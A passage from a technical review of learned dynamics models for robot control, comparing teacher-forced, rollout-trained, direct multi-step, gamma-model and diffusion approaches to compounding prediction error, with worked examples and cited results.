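Here ẑ(k+1) is a prediction from recorded features up to step k, and z̃(j+1) is the prediction after j steps of a rollout from z(1). The first sum runs from k = 1 to T − 1 and the second from j = 2 to T − 1. The first term is an average but the second is a sum, so with equal weights, T = 16 and errors of the same size everywhere, a full rollout would contribute 14 times as much as teacher forcing.

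The paper's loss weights differ by task. A short-horizon model of a robot arm uses both the teacher-forcing and rollout terms with weight 1. The long-horizon model of the same arm and the models for pushing a T-shaped block use only teacher forcing, while the models for navigating mazes use only the rollout term. The encoders and architectures also differ, and the experiments vary the planning method rather than the weights, so they do not show what the rollout term contributes.

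Task failures can come from the planner rather than the model. With an ordinary planner, the robot arm failed all 50 attempts to pick up and place a cup and all 50 with a box. When the researchers supplied an image of the grasp as an intermediate goal, the same model succeeded in 80% of attempts. The paper concludes that the model's predictions were good enough, but the planner had failed to find a route that first moved away from the goal.

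Latent models can also fail in a way that neither term prevents. If the encoder is trained together with the predictor, it can give every image the same features, which makes the predictions perfect but useless. V-JEPA 2 avoids this by keeping its encoder fixed. *SkyJEPA* (Rao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained the encoder of a quadrotor model but added a penalty that keeps the features spread out.

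The SkyJEPA model trains only on rollouts, each 20 steps (one second) long. At 60 steps, its rollout error was about 1.4 times its teacher-forced error, while the ratio was 2.4 for a model that predicted the physical state directly. The comparison does not separate the effect of the latent features from that of the training loss. A low ratio also does not imply a low rollout error, since the teacher-forced error may be high.

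The position errors suggest that built-in physics mattered more than either. The direct model's error was 8.80 metres. The latent model's was 5.56 metres with a generic decoder and 1.43 metres with a decoder that integrated the equations of motion. A latent model trained to reconstruct the physical state had an error of 1.53 metres with the same physics-based decoder.

### The Robotic World Model and its reproduction

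Work on a four-legged robot compares teacher forcing and rollout training more directly. The Robotic World Model, by Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), is a recurrent model trained on its own rollouts. In its standard setting, it reads 32 recorded steps to fill its memory and then predicts 8 steps from its own output. Singh rebuilt the model and confirmed before training that its losses and gradients exactly matched those of the released code.

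Singh trained both versions on five splits of the data, each withholding a different pair of the ten recorded episodes, with three random seeds per version. At 368 steps, 46 times the length of the training rollouts, the teacher-forced model's error was 5.9 times as high as the rollout-trained model's. The rollout-trained model had the lower error on all ten episodes (p = 0.002). When Singh trained for four times as long on one split, the ratio was still 4.6, which suggests that short training does not explain the gap.

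At one step, the order reversed. The teacher-forced model was slightly more accurate on 300 short windows, as expected given that it was trained on exactly that target. This evidence is weaker than the long-horizon result because the teacher-forced model was more accurate in only six of the ten episodes (p = 0.20).

The earlier comparison with simple baselines showed that the teacher-forced model did worse than a constant prediction at 368 steps, so the factor of 5.9 compares a working model with a failed one.

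The experiments do not establish which training horizon is best. After 2,500 updates, two shorter histories and two longer forecasts had lower error than the standard history length of 32 and forecast length of 8, but four test trajectories were too few for any of the differences to be statistically significant. The ranking also changed with longer training.

Singh used 10,000 rows of data, or 200 seconds of walking, from one robot with one gait on flat ground. This is 0.13% of the amount the original work used. Singh did not train a policy, so the study found an advantage in prediction but did not test control.

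The reproduction also found a bug in the released evaluation code, which gave the model each action one step late. The delay raised the released model's error by 55% at one step and 37% at 32 steps. By 100 steps, the effect was too small to distinguish from chance, so a long-horizon score alone could easily have hidden the bug.

### When the model's uncertainty is too small

RWM-U, a follow-up by the same team, has five prediction heads and lowers the reward wherever they disagree, which should keep a policy away from states where the model is unreliable. Singh tested whether the disagreement matches the actual error. If the errors were normally distributed with the predicted spread, 68% would lie within one standard deviation, but only 4.6% did for the released model at 100 steps.

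Two design choices help explain the shortfall. The heads share one recurrent network, so the members have 89% of their parameters in common and tend to make the same mistakes. The rollout also feeds the average of the five predictions back to every member, so their histories never diverge and the spread does not accumulate as the error does. Letting each member follow its own predictions raised coverage to 33%. Even at one step, before any error had accumulated, coverage was only 16%.

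Each head also predicts a standard deviation of its own, but the training loss drives it to zero. The loss draws a random prediction with mean μ and standard deviation σ and takes its squared distance from the target y. On average this equals

(μ − y)² + σ²,

which is lowest at σ = 0 however noisy the data are. The value-aware losses that Voelcker and colleagues corrected contain a similar variance term. Training with the likelihood of the prediction avoids the problem, and in Singh's test on artificial data it recovered the true noise level.

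The disagreement between heads is still useful for ranking rollouts. At 100 steps its rank correlation with the true error was 0.90, so a planner could use it to choose the more reliable of two rollouts. It cannot be used directly as a safety distance, because the released model's spread at that horizon had to be multiplied by 31 to cover 68% of the errors. A predicted uncertainty of one centimetre would therefore correspond to 31 centimetres.

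## Models that predict a distant state directly

The training methods described so far improve a model that still takes its own predictions as input. A direct multi-step model is built to predict the state h steps ahead in one evaluation, using the present state and some information about the coming actions. It never takes a predicted state as input, so the term L·e(k) disappears from the error recursion, and the error at horizon h is the model's fitting error at that horizon.

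A model that predicts a distant state directly has to learn a harder function than a one-step model does. If the real system stretches small differences by 10% a step, the true map from the present state to the state 50 steps ahead stretches them 117-fold, and the model has to fit this steep function. It also needs information about what the robot will do in the meantime. The four main designs differ mostly in how they supply that information.

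| Design | Input besides the present state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| One predictor per horizon | The h planned actions | The state after h steps |
| Trajectory-based model | The number h and the controller's parameters | The state after h steps |
| Discounted-future model | The next action, with a policy for all later ones | A random future state, with no time attached |
| Any-step model | Between 1 and m planned actions | The state after the last of them |

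### One predictor per horizon

Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, trained H separate functions. The function F̂_h takes the starting state and the next h actions, and its loss is the average distance to the recorded state h steps later:

‖F̂_h(s(0), a(0), …, a(h−1)) − s(h)‖₁.

To simulate a policy, the user applies it to the real starting state to get a(0), predicts ŝ(1) with F̂_1, and applies the policy to ŝ(1) to get a(1). F̂_2 then predicts ŝ(2) from the starting state and both actions, and so on. The predicted states are used only to choose actions.

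The paper compares bounds on the error in a policy's total reward over H steps. Let K be the fastest rate at which the reward can change with the state. The bounds are

chained model: K · Σ (H − h) · (one-step error at step h)
direct model: K · Σ (error of F̂_h),

with both sums running from h = 1 to H − 1. An early one-step error counts many times because it displaces every later state. With H = 8 and a one-step error of ε throughout, the chained bound is 28Kε. The direct bound is lower if the seven direct errors average less than 4ε.

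Asadi and colleagues prove that, for a small network with bounded weights, the part of the error due to limited data grows slowly with the horizon h. But they treat the training error as equal at all horizons, although predicting eight steps ahead is usually harder to learn than predicting one. The proof also assumes that the policy acts in a predicted state as it would in the true one, which is false for a feedback policy such as the braking rule described earlier. Errors can therefore still accumulate through the policy's choices, though not when a planner tests a fixed sequence of actions.

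The experiments used three simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-link arm and landing a spacecraft. The models generated rollouts of up to eight steps to estimate the policy's value during learning. Over 100 runs per task, learning with the direct model matched or beat learning with the one-step model. When the models instead helped to choose actions, the benefit was largest midway through training, because the models were too inaccurate to help early on and the learned value function was good enough without them later. Training H functions takes H times as much computation, but the total running time was always less than double.

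The basic model is deterministic, so it can completely fail to predict a danger. In a small maze game, the agent had to avoid a ghost that moved at random. The ghost was equally likely to go either way, so the model predicted the average of the two moves, which was that the ghost would stay where it was. This made the model useless for planning. Asadi and colleagues did better with several functions per horizon, each representing one possible outcome, and a learned probability for each function.

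Another drawback is that the input grows with the horizon. With four possible actions, there are 65,536 different eight-action sequences, and most will be missing from the data.

### Predicting from a controller's parameters

A long action sequence often comes from a simple rule. Lambert, Wilcox and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Accurate Long-term Dynamics for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the actions with the parameters θ of the controller that produces them:

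ŝ(k+h) = F̂(s(k), h, θ).

For a simulated arm with five joints, 500 steps of motor commands contain 2,500 numbers, while the controller has 15 parameters. The basic version is trained to minimise the squared error of the predicted state, and a probabilistic version is trained to maximise the likelihood of the recorded state.

Any two points in a recording form a training example, because the controller stays the same throughout. A recording of 200 steps yields 19,900 examples instead of about 200. A hundred such recordings yield about two million, from which the researchers drew 100,000 at random. However, these examples overlap heavily and come from at most a hundred controllers. On the arm, the model still predicted better than one-step models when the recordings were few or short.

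The tests covered the arm, a cart and pole, and a quadrotor. Below 25 steps, the trajectory-based model was less accurate than one-step models. At long horizons, its mean squared error was up to ten times lower, even though the one-step models received the recorded actions. The evidence from a real quadrotor is weaker than that from simulation, because all 16 flights used the same controller settings and the researchers tested the model on its training flights.

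They also used the models to predict the total reward of a trial. The table shows the mean squared error over 100 trajectories.

| Method | Cart and pole | Arm |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory-based model | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| One-step model with the recorded actions | 0.057 | 0.485 |
| One-step model with actions computed from predicted states | 0.979 | 0.072 |
| Neural network that outputs the total reward directly | 0.446 | 0.074 |

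The network in the last row had the same information as the trajectory-based model, so learning the intermediate states clearly helped. The comparison with one-step models is less fair because the arm's 15 parameters include the target angle of each joint. A working controller brings the joints close to their targets, so the input already contains part of the information about the arm's distant state.

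The trajectory-based model made better long predictions, but the one-step model produced the best control in cart-and-pole trials, when the planner made a new plan after every step. When the planner instead chose its actions once, at the start of a trial, the trajectory-based model gave better results than the one-step model. Frequent replanning also reduces the training data available to the trajectory-based model, because its examples need stretches in which the controller does not change.

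The main limitation is that the model covers only one family of controllers. If every recorded controller steers smoothly towards a target, the model has no input that represents an emergency stop halfway, so a planner could not check that manoeuvre without a second model.

### The discounted distribution of future states

A third design does not require the user to choose a horizon. In *Generative Temporal Difference Learning for Infinite-Horizon Prediction*, Janner, Mordatch and Levine (2020) introduced the γ-model, which outputs a random state from the future of a given policy. Suppose the robot takes action a(0), then follows the policy, and stops after each step with probability 1 − γ. The model predicts where it stops. If p_k is the distribution of the state after k steps, the model's target is

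μ = (1 − γ) · (p₁ + γ·p₂ + γ²·p₃ + …).

With γ = 0.99, the average stopping time is 100 steps. The model needs no long recordings, because it builds the distribution from single transitions:

1. Take a recorded state s, action a and next state s′.
2. With probability 1 − γ, use s′ as the target.
3. Otherwise, let the policy choose an action in s′, sample a future state from a slowly updated copy of the model, and use that as the target.
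4. Adjust the model to make the target more probable, given s and a.

The basic loss is the negative log-likelihood of the target. Janner and colleagues used variants of it suited to two kinds of generative network. The training transitions may come from any policy, even though the model predicts states under only one.

Line 3 is bootstrapping, which means training a model on its own estimates, and it brings back a form of accumulated error. Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Difference Flows*, prove that an exact update multiplies the distance between the predicted and true distributions by at most γ. If imperfect fitting adds an error of up to ε each time, then

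error after the update ≤ γ · (error before) + ε,

which levels off at ε/(1 − γ). This is the rollout recursion with γ in place of L. The limit is 20ε for γ = 0.95 and 100ε for γ = 0.99. It stays finite even for an unstable system, because the model always starts from a recorded state s′. But ε has to cover every state and action, including actions that the policy would take and the recordings do not contain.

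Engineers can trade one kind of error accumulation for the other by chaining predictions from a γ-model with a smaller γ. Covering 95% of the distribution for γ = 0.99 takes a 299-step rollout with a one-step model. By Janner and colleagues' formula, it takes 59 evaluations of a γ-model with γ = 0.8, or 14 with γ = 0.95. Their control experiments used a single evaluation with γ = 0.8 and a learned value function for the more distant future. The resulting algorithm learned twice as fast as a standard model-free method and reached the same final performance.

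### Longer horizons with flow matching

According to Farebrother and colleagues, bootstrapping kept earlier models of this type from predicting accurately beyond 20 to 50 steps. Their remedy uses flow matching, in which a network learns a velocity field v that carries random noise to a realistic sample in small moves. The obvious way to combine this with bootstrapping is to generate a complete sample with the old copy of the model and train the new model to move towards it. Their preferred method, TD²-CFM, follows the old copy only part of the way and trains the new model to match its velocity there:

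loss = (1 − γ) · ‖v(x) − u(x)‖² + γ · ‖v(x′) − v_old(x′)‖².

Here x is a point between noise and the recorded next state, u(x) is the velocity that leads to that state, and x′ is a point on the old copy's path. The paper proves that the obvious method's gradient has an extra variance term with a factor of γ², so the difference matters most at long horizons.

The researchers tested this on simulated tasks with γ = 0.99 and compared it with two older kinds of generative network, a generative adversarial network (GAN) and a variational autoencoder (VAE). The table gives the mean squared error of the value estimates.

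| System | GAN | VAE | Obvious flow method | TD²-CFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass in a maze | 1,257 | 1,822 | 356 | 8.7 |
| Cheetah | 2,463 | 1,284 | 229 | 135 |
| Quadruped | 2,635 | 1,156 | 525 | 142 |
| Walker | 3,691 | 2,458 | 225 | 28 |

TD²-CFM reduced the value error by a factor of 1.7 to 41 compared with the obvious flow method. On the three robots with legs, it reduced the distance between the predicted and true state distributions by only 8% to 14%. The two measures can diverge because errors in states with little reward barely affect the value. A safety cost that is zero almost everywhere would depend on a different part of the distribution, and these value errors do not measure accuracy there.

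Adding a description of the policy to the model's input can make the model less dependent on a single policy. A planner using such a model compared 256 policies at every step and improved on the original policy's reward by roughly 30%. Recorded data also limit the method. *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (2026) notes that real data sets have truncated horizons and come from different policies.

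For safety, the main limitation is that the model does not indicate when a predicted state will occur. Janner and colleagues argue that decisions do not require this information, because the expected discounted reward is the average reward of the sampled states divided by 1 − γ. Expected cost can be calculated the same way, but the probability of a violation cannot. For example, suppose γ = 0.99 and a robot has two possible plans. Under the first, it is certain to be in the forbidden zone at the next step and never again. Under the second, it has a 1% chance of entering the zone at the next step and never leaving. Both plans put exactly 1% of the predicted distribution inside the zone, although the probability of a violation is 100% under the first and 1% under the second.

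### Any-step models

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Any-step Dynamics Model Improves Future Predictions for Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used one recurrent network for all horizons up to m steps. The network takes a state and k actions, for any k from 1 to m, and outputs a normal distribution for the state and reward after the last action. Training maximises the log-likelihood of the recorded outcome, averaged over all k.

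To predict the next state, the method picks k at random and starts from the state k steps back. The first few predictions can start from recorded states. After m steps, every available starting state is a prediction, so the method must again build predictions on earlier predictions, but it uses fewer of them to get from the recording to the final state.

*ADM-v2* (Lin, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) encodes the starting state as the network's memory, then updates that memory with actions alone. A long rollout is split into windows of m steps, and the model takes a predicted state as input only at the start of each window after the first. With m = 10, this happens 99 times in a 1,000-step rollout instead of 999. Within a window, the model still updates its memory step by step, and the gradient passes through every update. The model therefore resembles a latent world model trained with a multi-step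 loss, and is direct only in that it does not reuse decoded states within a window.

The paper bounds the error in a policy's predicted return. Let δ₁ be the largest average error of a one-step prediction and δ_max the largest for any horizon up to m. The bound is tighter than for a one-step model if

δ_max < δ₁ · (1 − γ^m)/(1 − γ).

For γ = 0.99 and m = 5, the condition allows the direct predictions to be up to 4.9 times less accurate than a one-step prediction. Lin and colleagues report that their model met this condition in experiments. Policies trained on its full-length rollouts set new records on two standard collections of recorded control data, while policies trained on full-length rollouts from other models were worse.

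Both versions predict the same state from several starting points and use the disagreement between the predictions as a measure of uncertainty. The training algorithm then lowers the estimated value of actions where the disagreement is large. The supporting theorem assumes that the disagreement, multiplied by some constant, is at least as large as the true error, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee this theoretically. All the predictions come from one network, so they may make the same mistake, as the five heads of the four-legged robot's model did.

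### When neighbouring horizons contradict each other

The state after eight steps is also the state three steps after the fifth, so predictions for different horizons should be consistent. Chaining guarantees this consistency, which direct models can lack. Asadi and colleagues count 2^(H−1) ways to combine their predictors into one H-step prediction, or 128 for eight steps, and the results generally differ. On the two-link arm, averaging many of these combinations predicted the eighth state more accurately than F̂_8 alone or eight chained one-step predictions.

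Averaging helps with a single state, but a planner that enforces a safety limit has to check every step. Suppose the wheeled robot drives straight ahead at its top speed of one metre per second, or 2 centimetres per step, and the forbidden zone covers its path from 1.00 to 1.10 metres. A direct model predicts positions 8 centimetres too low up to step 10 and 8 centimetres too high from step 11 on:

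| Step | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True position (m) | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.08 | 1.10 |
| Predicted position (m) | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 1.14 | 1.16 | 1.18 |

The robot is in the zone at all six steps, but every predicted position is outside it, so the planner accepts the plan. A chained model whose predictions were always 8 centimetres too low would have the same average error, but it would predict 1.00 metres at step 12, so the planner would reject the plan. Measuring error separately at each horizon does not distinguish the two models.

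The planner can catch this contradiction by checking the distance between successive predictions. A jump of 18 centimetres is impossible for a robot that covers 2 centimetres per step. A failed check means at least one prediction is wrong, but it doesn't identify which, so the safe response is to reject the plan or to treat the whole stretch between the two positions as occupied.

Separate predictors are the most prone to such jumps because they share no parameters. Trajectory-based models use one network for all horizons, so sudden jumps are less likely but still possible. In *ADM-v2*, the predictions within a window share one evolving memory. However, its parallel rollout method runs m such predictions from different starting points and picks one at random at each step, so neighbouring states can come from different histories. Diffusion models instead generate all the steps of a trajectory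 together.

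## When multi-step training lowers error and when it raises it

Multi-step training improved predictions in most of the experiments described so far, but in some it made no difference or made them worse. In *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control*, Somalwar, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain much of this pattern for linear systems, where the errors can be calculated. The better objective depends on whether the model's input contains the whole state. If it does, one-step training gives the most accurate rollouts once there is enough data, but if part of the state is missing or the sensor is noisy, multi-step training does better.

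### The three predictors

In their analysis, a fixed matrix maps the current state and action to the next state, with random process noise added at every step. A sensor returns a reading o(k), which may omit part of the state and may contain measurement noise. The training data are one long recording of N steps. Every predictor is linear and uses only the latest reading and the planned actions.

The paper compares a one-step model trained with the one-step loss, the same model trained with the multi-step loss (with equal weights on all H steps), and a direct multi-step model with a separate linear map for each step.

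For a robot with four state variables, two motor commands and H = 5, the first two predictors have 24 parameters each and the direct model has 280. *Learning with Imperfect Models* (2025), an earlier paper by the same team, compared the one-step loss with the direct model. The 2026 paper adds proofs for the multi-step loss and an analysis of control.

### When the model sees the whole state

If the readings show the full state without noise, all three predictors approach the best possible prediction as N grows, and the remaining estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Somalwar and colleagues prove that for large N, this error is no larger with the one-step loss than with the multi-step loss, and no larger with the multi-step loss than with the direct model.

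The simplest case is a single number that follows s(k+1) = c·s(k) + w(k), where the noise w has variance 1 and c lies between −1 and 1. Their formulas give these estimation errors h steps ahead:

one-step loss: h²·c^(2(h−1)) / N
direct model: [1 + 3c² + 5c⁴ + … + (2h − 1)·c^(2(h−1))] / N.

The odd numbers from 1 to 2h − 1 add up to h², so the two errors become equal as c approaches 1. For smaller c, the direct model has the larger error. Five steps ahead, its error is 14.3/N compared with 10.8/N when c = 0.9. When c = 0.5, its error is 2.2/N compared with 0.10/N, or about 23 times as large.

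The direct model is at a disadvantage because its five-step target contains the noise of five steps, while a one-step target contains the noise of only one. It also has to estimate the five-step coefficient separately, although that coefficient is just c⁵. With c = 0.5, c⁵ is only 0.03, so a chained model gets it nearly right from any reasonable estimate of c. A model trained with the multi-step loss is also affected by the accumulated noise, but it has no extra parameters, so its error falls in between.

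This ordering depends on whether the noise is in the dynamics or in the readings. When the only noise is in the dynamics, the one-step loss already uses all the recording's information about c. The two-step loss that Benechehab and colleagues analysed could do better because their noise was in the readings.

Simulations of a system with two state variables matched the formulas. The first eigenvalue was fixed at 0.75, and the second was 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9. Unlike in the one-variable case, raising the second eigenvalue did not close the gap between the predictors, because the first stayed at 0.75.

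### When part of the state is missing

With incomplete or noisy readings, some error remains even after unlimited training data. The order is now reversed, with the direct model leaving the least error, followed by the multi-step loss and then the one-step loss, though ties are possible.

Training the direct model minimises H-step error over all sets of linear maps. The multi-step loss minimises the same error, but only over the maps that a chained one-step model can produce. Training with the one-step loss also produces one of these chained models, but it minimises one-step error, so the model's H-step error cannot be lower than the minimum found with the multi-step loss.

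A worked example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose

s(k+1) = 0.9·s(k) + w(k) and o(k) = s(k) + v(k),

where w and v are independent noises of variance 1. The state then has variance 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26, and the reading has variance 6.26, so 84% of the reading's variance comes from the state. The best prediction of the reading h steps ahead multiplies the latest reading by 0.84 × 0.9^h. The factor 0.84 is a discount for measurement noise.

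Training on the one-step loss gives a coefficient of 0.756, which is the best value for predicting one step ahead. Chaining the model five times gives 0.756⁵ = 0.25, but the best five-step coefficient is 0.84 × 0.59 = 0.50, where 0.84 is the discount for noise and 0.59 is the system's decay over five steps. The chained coefficient is too small because the model applies the noise discount at every step, although only its first input is a noisy reading.

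Minimizing the multi-step loss gives g = 0.852, the single coefficient whose powers g, g², …, g⁵ most closely fit all five best coefficients together.

| Step | One-step loss | Multi-step loss | Direct model (best possible) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.756 | 0.852 | 0.756 |
| 2 | 0.572 | 0.726 | 0.681 |
| 3 | 0.433 | 0.618 | 0.613 |
| 4 | 0.327 | 0.527 | 0.551 |
| 5 | 0.247 | 0.449 | 0.496 |

Compared with the one-step loss, the multi-step loss raises the mean squared error at the first step from 2.68 to 2.74 but lowers it at the fifth step from 5.11 to 4.74. The direct model's error at the fifth step is 4.72. Most of this error is noise that no model could predict, so a coefficient that is wrong by half raises the total error by only 8%.

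Missing information can also cause the opposite error, where a chained model predicts that a disturbance will last longer than it does. In one of the paper's examples, a hidden second variable continually affects the measured one. Both eigenvalues of the true system are 0.9, but minimizing the one-step loss gives a coefficient of 0.99. Twenty steps ahead, the chained model multiplies the reading by 0.80, while the best coefficient for that horizon is 0.37.

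Error in chained predictions sometimes comes from the one-step training loss rather than from chaining itself. In the worked example, a one-step coefficient of 0.869 would give exactly the right prediction at step five, but minimizing the one-step loss does not favor that value. Green, Day and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, prove a similar result for linear models that use the last two readings: for every direct two-step model, some one-step model gives identical predictions when chained. The direct model still has an advantage because a single one-step model cannot match the best coefficients at all five steps.

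For nonlinear models, chaining a one-step model can give lower error than using a direct model. If the one-step model contains the product of the last two readings, applying it twice also produces squares and higher products, which a direct model of the same form lacks. Green and colleagues tested this with neural networks that had two hidden units and predicted two steps ahead on a standard forecasting data set. The chained networks had lower error than the direct ones on both training and test data, although their results varied more between runs. Direct models therefore have less bias for the linear predictors that Somalwar and colleagues study, but not for every network.

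### What happens in a control loop

Somalwar and colleagues also used the three predictors for control. At every step, the controller chose the H actions that minimised the predicted sum of squared readings and squared actions, then carried out the first one. This sum measures effort and distance from the target, not safety violations.

They prove that when the whole state is observed and the data set is large, the one-step loss leads to a control cost at least as close to the optimum as the multi-step loss does, apart from a term that shrinks exponentially with H. A simulation with eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.75 and H = 20 was consistent with this. In the simulation, the multi-step loss's control cost also approached the optimum more slowly than the direct model's, even though the multi-step loss gives more accurate predictions in this setting.

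When part of the state was hidden and both eigenvalues were 0.75, only the direct model produced a stabilising controller. This system is stable without control, so the controllers based on the other two predictors were worse than doing nothing. When one eigenvalue was 0.6 instead, training with the one-step loss failed to produce a stabilising controller if the data set was small.

The paper offers two explanations. First, a controller is guaranteed to be stable if its predictor is close enough to the true one, and the direct model has the smallest remaining error. Second, errors in the slowest-decaying directions dominate a long prediction, so multi-step training concentrates on those directions, which also matter most for stability. The second explanation applies equally to the multi-step loss, which failed, so it cannot explain the whole difference. The paper leaves a theory of these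 failures and of the direct model's control costs to future work.

### How far the theory reaches

The proofs cover stable linear systems and models that read only the latest observation. For partly observed systems, they also leave out actions, and they compare only the error that remains with unlimited data. With a small data set, the direct model's extra parameters can add more error than its lower bias removes.

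One simulation used nonlinear dynamics, in which one variable decays towards zero under random noise and its square drives a second variable. The predictors were fitted to 300 observations and tested at horizons from 5 to 25 steps, with errors averaged over 200 data sets. When the input contained both variables and the square of the first, the model trained with the one-step loss had the lowest error and the direct model had the highest. When the input was only a noisy reading of the second variable, the order was reversed. These results support both orderings, but including the square makes the dynamics linear apart from the noise, so the simulation is a mild test of nonlinearity and gives little information about neural networks trained on contacts, collisions or images.

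### The same question in economics

Economists have debated for decades whether to chain one-step forecasts ("iterated" forecasting) or fit a forecast to a particular horizon ("direct" forecasting). The argument for direct forecasts goes back at least to the statistician David Cox in 1961. Later theory tended to favour them, because a simple model of an economy is unlikely to be exactly right.

Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006), in *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods for forecasting macroeconomic time series*, compared the two methods on 170 monthly US series from 1959 to 2002. They refitted the models as they moved through the data, so each forecast used only earlier observations. The table gives the mean squared error of the direct forecast divided by that of the iterated one, averaged over the series. A ratio below 1 means the direct forecast had the lower error.

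| Series | Past months used | 3 months ahead | 6 | 12 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, wages and money (35) | 4 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Prices, wages and money (35) | 12 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| All others (135) | 4 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.09 |
| All others (135) | 12 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.11 |

Direct forecasts had a clear advantage only for prices, wages and money, and only when the models used four months of history. At the 12-month horizon, switching to a direct model with the same four months of history reduced the error on these series by 13%, while giving the iterated model 12 months of history reduced it by 20%. Marcellino and colleagues suggest that these series contain a large moving-average component, meaning that past random shocks affect the current value in a way that a few months of history cannot capture. The worked example, a persistent state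 read through a noisy sensor, has the same structure.

For most of the other series, direct forecasts did worse relative to iterated ones as the horizon grew, although iterating should do the most harm at long horizons. The likely reason is estimation error, since even the longest series had only 528 months of data. Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann, in *Variable Selection and Inference for Multiperiod Forecasting Problems*, reach a similar conclusion from theory and simulation: iterated forecasts are more accurate in small samples and at long horizons, while direct forecasts may be more accurate if the model leaves out some of the dynamics.

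A robot that records 50 readings a second collects 528 in about 11 seconds. Successive readings are similar, so they contain less information than the same number of independent readings would. But robotics data sets are usually still large enough that bias matters more relative to estimation error than it does in economics. The economic results are therefore better evidence for adding history than for avoiding direct models.

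### Telling the two cases apart

An engineer rarely knows in advance whether a model's input is complete. Four checks can help, and the first is often enough.

1. Add history. Give the one-step model several past readings and actions, and measure its one-step error on trajectories it has not seen. If the error falls, the original input was incomplete. In the worked example, a second reading lowers the one-step error from 2.68 to 2.51. It also lowers the chained model's five-step error from 5.11 to 4.69, which is less than the 4.72 that the best direct model achieves with a single reading.
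2. Compare the rollout with a direct model at the horizon the planner needs, giving both the same history. If the direct model is clearly more accurate on unseen trajectories, the chained model is probably still biased.
3. Repeat the comparison with half the data. Estimation error shrinks as data accumulate and bias does not, so a direct model whose advantage grows with more data is probably correcting a real bias.
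4. Consider where the noise comes from. In simulations by Green and colleagues, strong process noise tended to favour chaining, and strong measurement noise favoured direct models.

Good evidence supports starting with history. In *Indirect data-driven predictive control and the state-space predictor*, Reyes Premer, Khabbazi and Kircher (2026) treated recent readings and actions as the state of a linear one-step model and chained the model's predictions inside a controller. This controller performed as well as those using any of the existing multi-step predictors they tested, and better with small data sets because its model had fewer parameters.

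However, giving a chained model more past values can raise its variance. *Local Projections or VARs* (Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and colleagues, 2025) studies how economists estimate the effect of a single shock on later values, which resembles estimating the effect of one action on a robot's later states. In a simulation with 240 observations, a chained model with four past values was nearly unbiased up to four steps ahead, but its variance rose to about that of the direct estimate.

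The second check is necessary because ordinary statistical tests often miss the bias. Montiel Olea and colleagues give an example with 100 observations where the effects the model omits account for only 1% of the variance of its one-step errors. Yet if the chained estimate appears 2.5 times as precise as the direct one, its bias can be 2.3 times its own standard error. They recommend comparing the two estimates instead of relying on a test.

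If the direct model still has lower error once the history is long enough, switching to the multi-step loss is a smaller change than replacing the model. In the worked example with a single reading, the multi-step loss removes about 90% of the avoidable error in the five-step rollout without adding parameters.

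## Diffusion and sequence models that generate whole trajectories

A direct model outputs each future state separately, so its predictions for neighbouring steps can contradict one another. A diffusion model generates every step of a trajectory at once and trains on complete recorded stretches, so it also learns how neighbouring steps fit together. In the most detailed comparison, a diffusion model's error grew more slowly than a chained model's but was higher for the first three steps. The evidence supports a weaker claim than the one several papers make, that joint generation avoids compounding error.

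### Adding noise and learning to remove it

Take a recorded trajectory τ, such as 50 successive positions and velocities of the wheeled robot, scaled so that typical values are around 1. Training mixes it with random noise at one of N levels:

τ_i = √w_i · τ + √(1 − w_i) · ε.

Here ε contains one random number for every entry of τ. The weight w_i falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the level i rises from 1 to N, so almost nothing of the recording remains at level N.

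A network receives the noisy trajectory τ_i and its noise level i, and outputs an estimate ε̂ of the noise ε. The loss is ‖ε − ε̂(τ_i, i)‖². The network can learn this task because real trajectories are regular. For instance, a position far from both of its neighbours probably contains a lot of noise.

An estimate of the noise also gives an estimate of the clean trajectory:

τ̂ = (τ_i − √(1 − w_i) · ε̂) / √w_i.

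Suppose one entry is 1.00, w_i is 0.64 and the noise is 0.5. The noisy value is then 0.8 × 1.00 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.10. If the network estimates the noise as 0.4, the recovered value is (1.10 − 0.24)/0.8 = 1.075.

To generate a new trajectory, the user runs the process backwards:

1. Fill the array with random noise and set i = N.
2. Estimate the noise and compute τ̂.
3. Replace the array with a weighted combination of itself and τ̂, plus a little fresh noise. This gives a trajectory at level i − 1.
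4. Lower i by 1 and return to step 2 until no noise remains.

Removing the noise gradually lets the model produce one of several possible outcomes instead of their average. In the earlier obstacle example, half the recordings pass on the left and half on the right. A very noisy input fits both routes, so the best estimate is their average, which runs through the obstacle. As the noise falls, the array happens to lean towards one side, later estimates favour that side, and the finished trajectory passes the obstacle there.

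### Diffuser

Janner, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, used this process for control. Their planner, Diffuser, generates an array in which each column contains the state and action for one time step. Its network applies convolutions along the time axis, so in one denoising step each entry depends only on nearby columns. Over many denoising steps, information spreads along the whole plan. The user can choose the planning horizon after training by changing the number of columns.

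The recordings contain good and bad behaviour, so the planner also needs a way to favour good trajectories. A second network, J, learns to predict total reward from a noisy trajectory. Diffuser then samples approximately from p(τ) · exp(J(τ)), where p is the distribution of trajectories in the data. The gradient of the logarithm of this product is the gradient of log p plus the gradient of J, so guidance only has to add a push along the gradient of J to each denoising step. The full loop is:

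1. Observe the present state s and fill the array with noise.
2. Compute the mean μ of the next, less noisy array.
3. Shift the mean to μ + αΣ∇J(μ), where Σ is the variance of the fresh noise and α sets the strength of the guidance, and sample the next array around it.
4. Overwrite the first state in the array with s.
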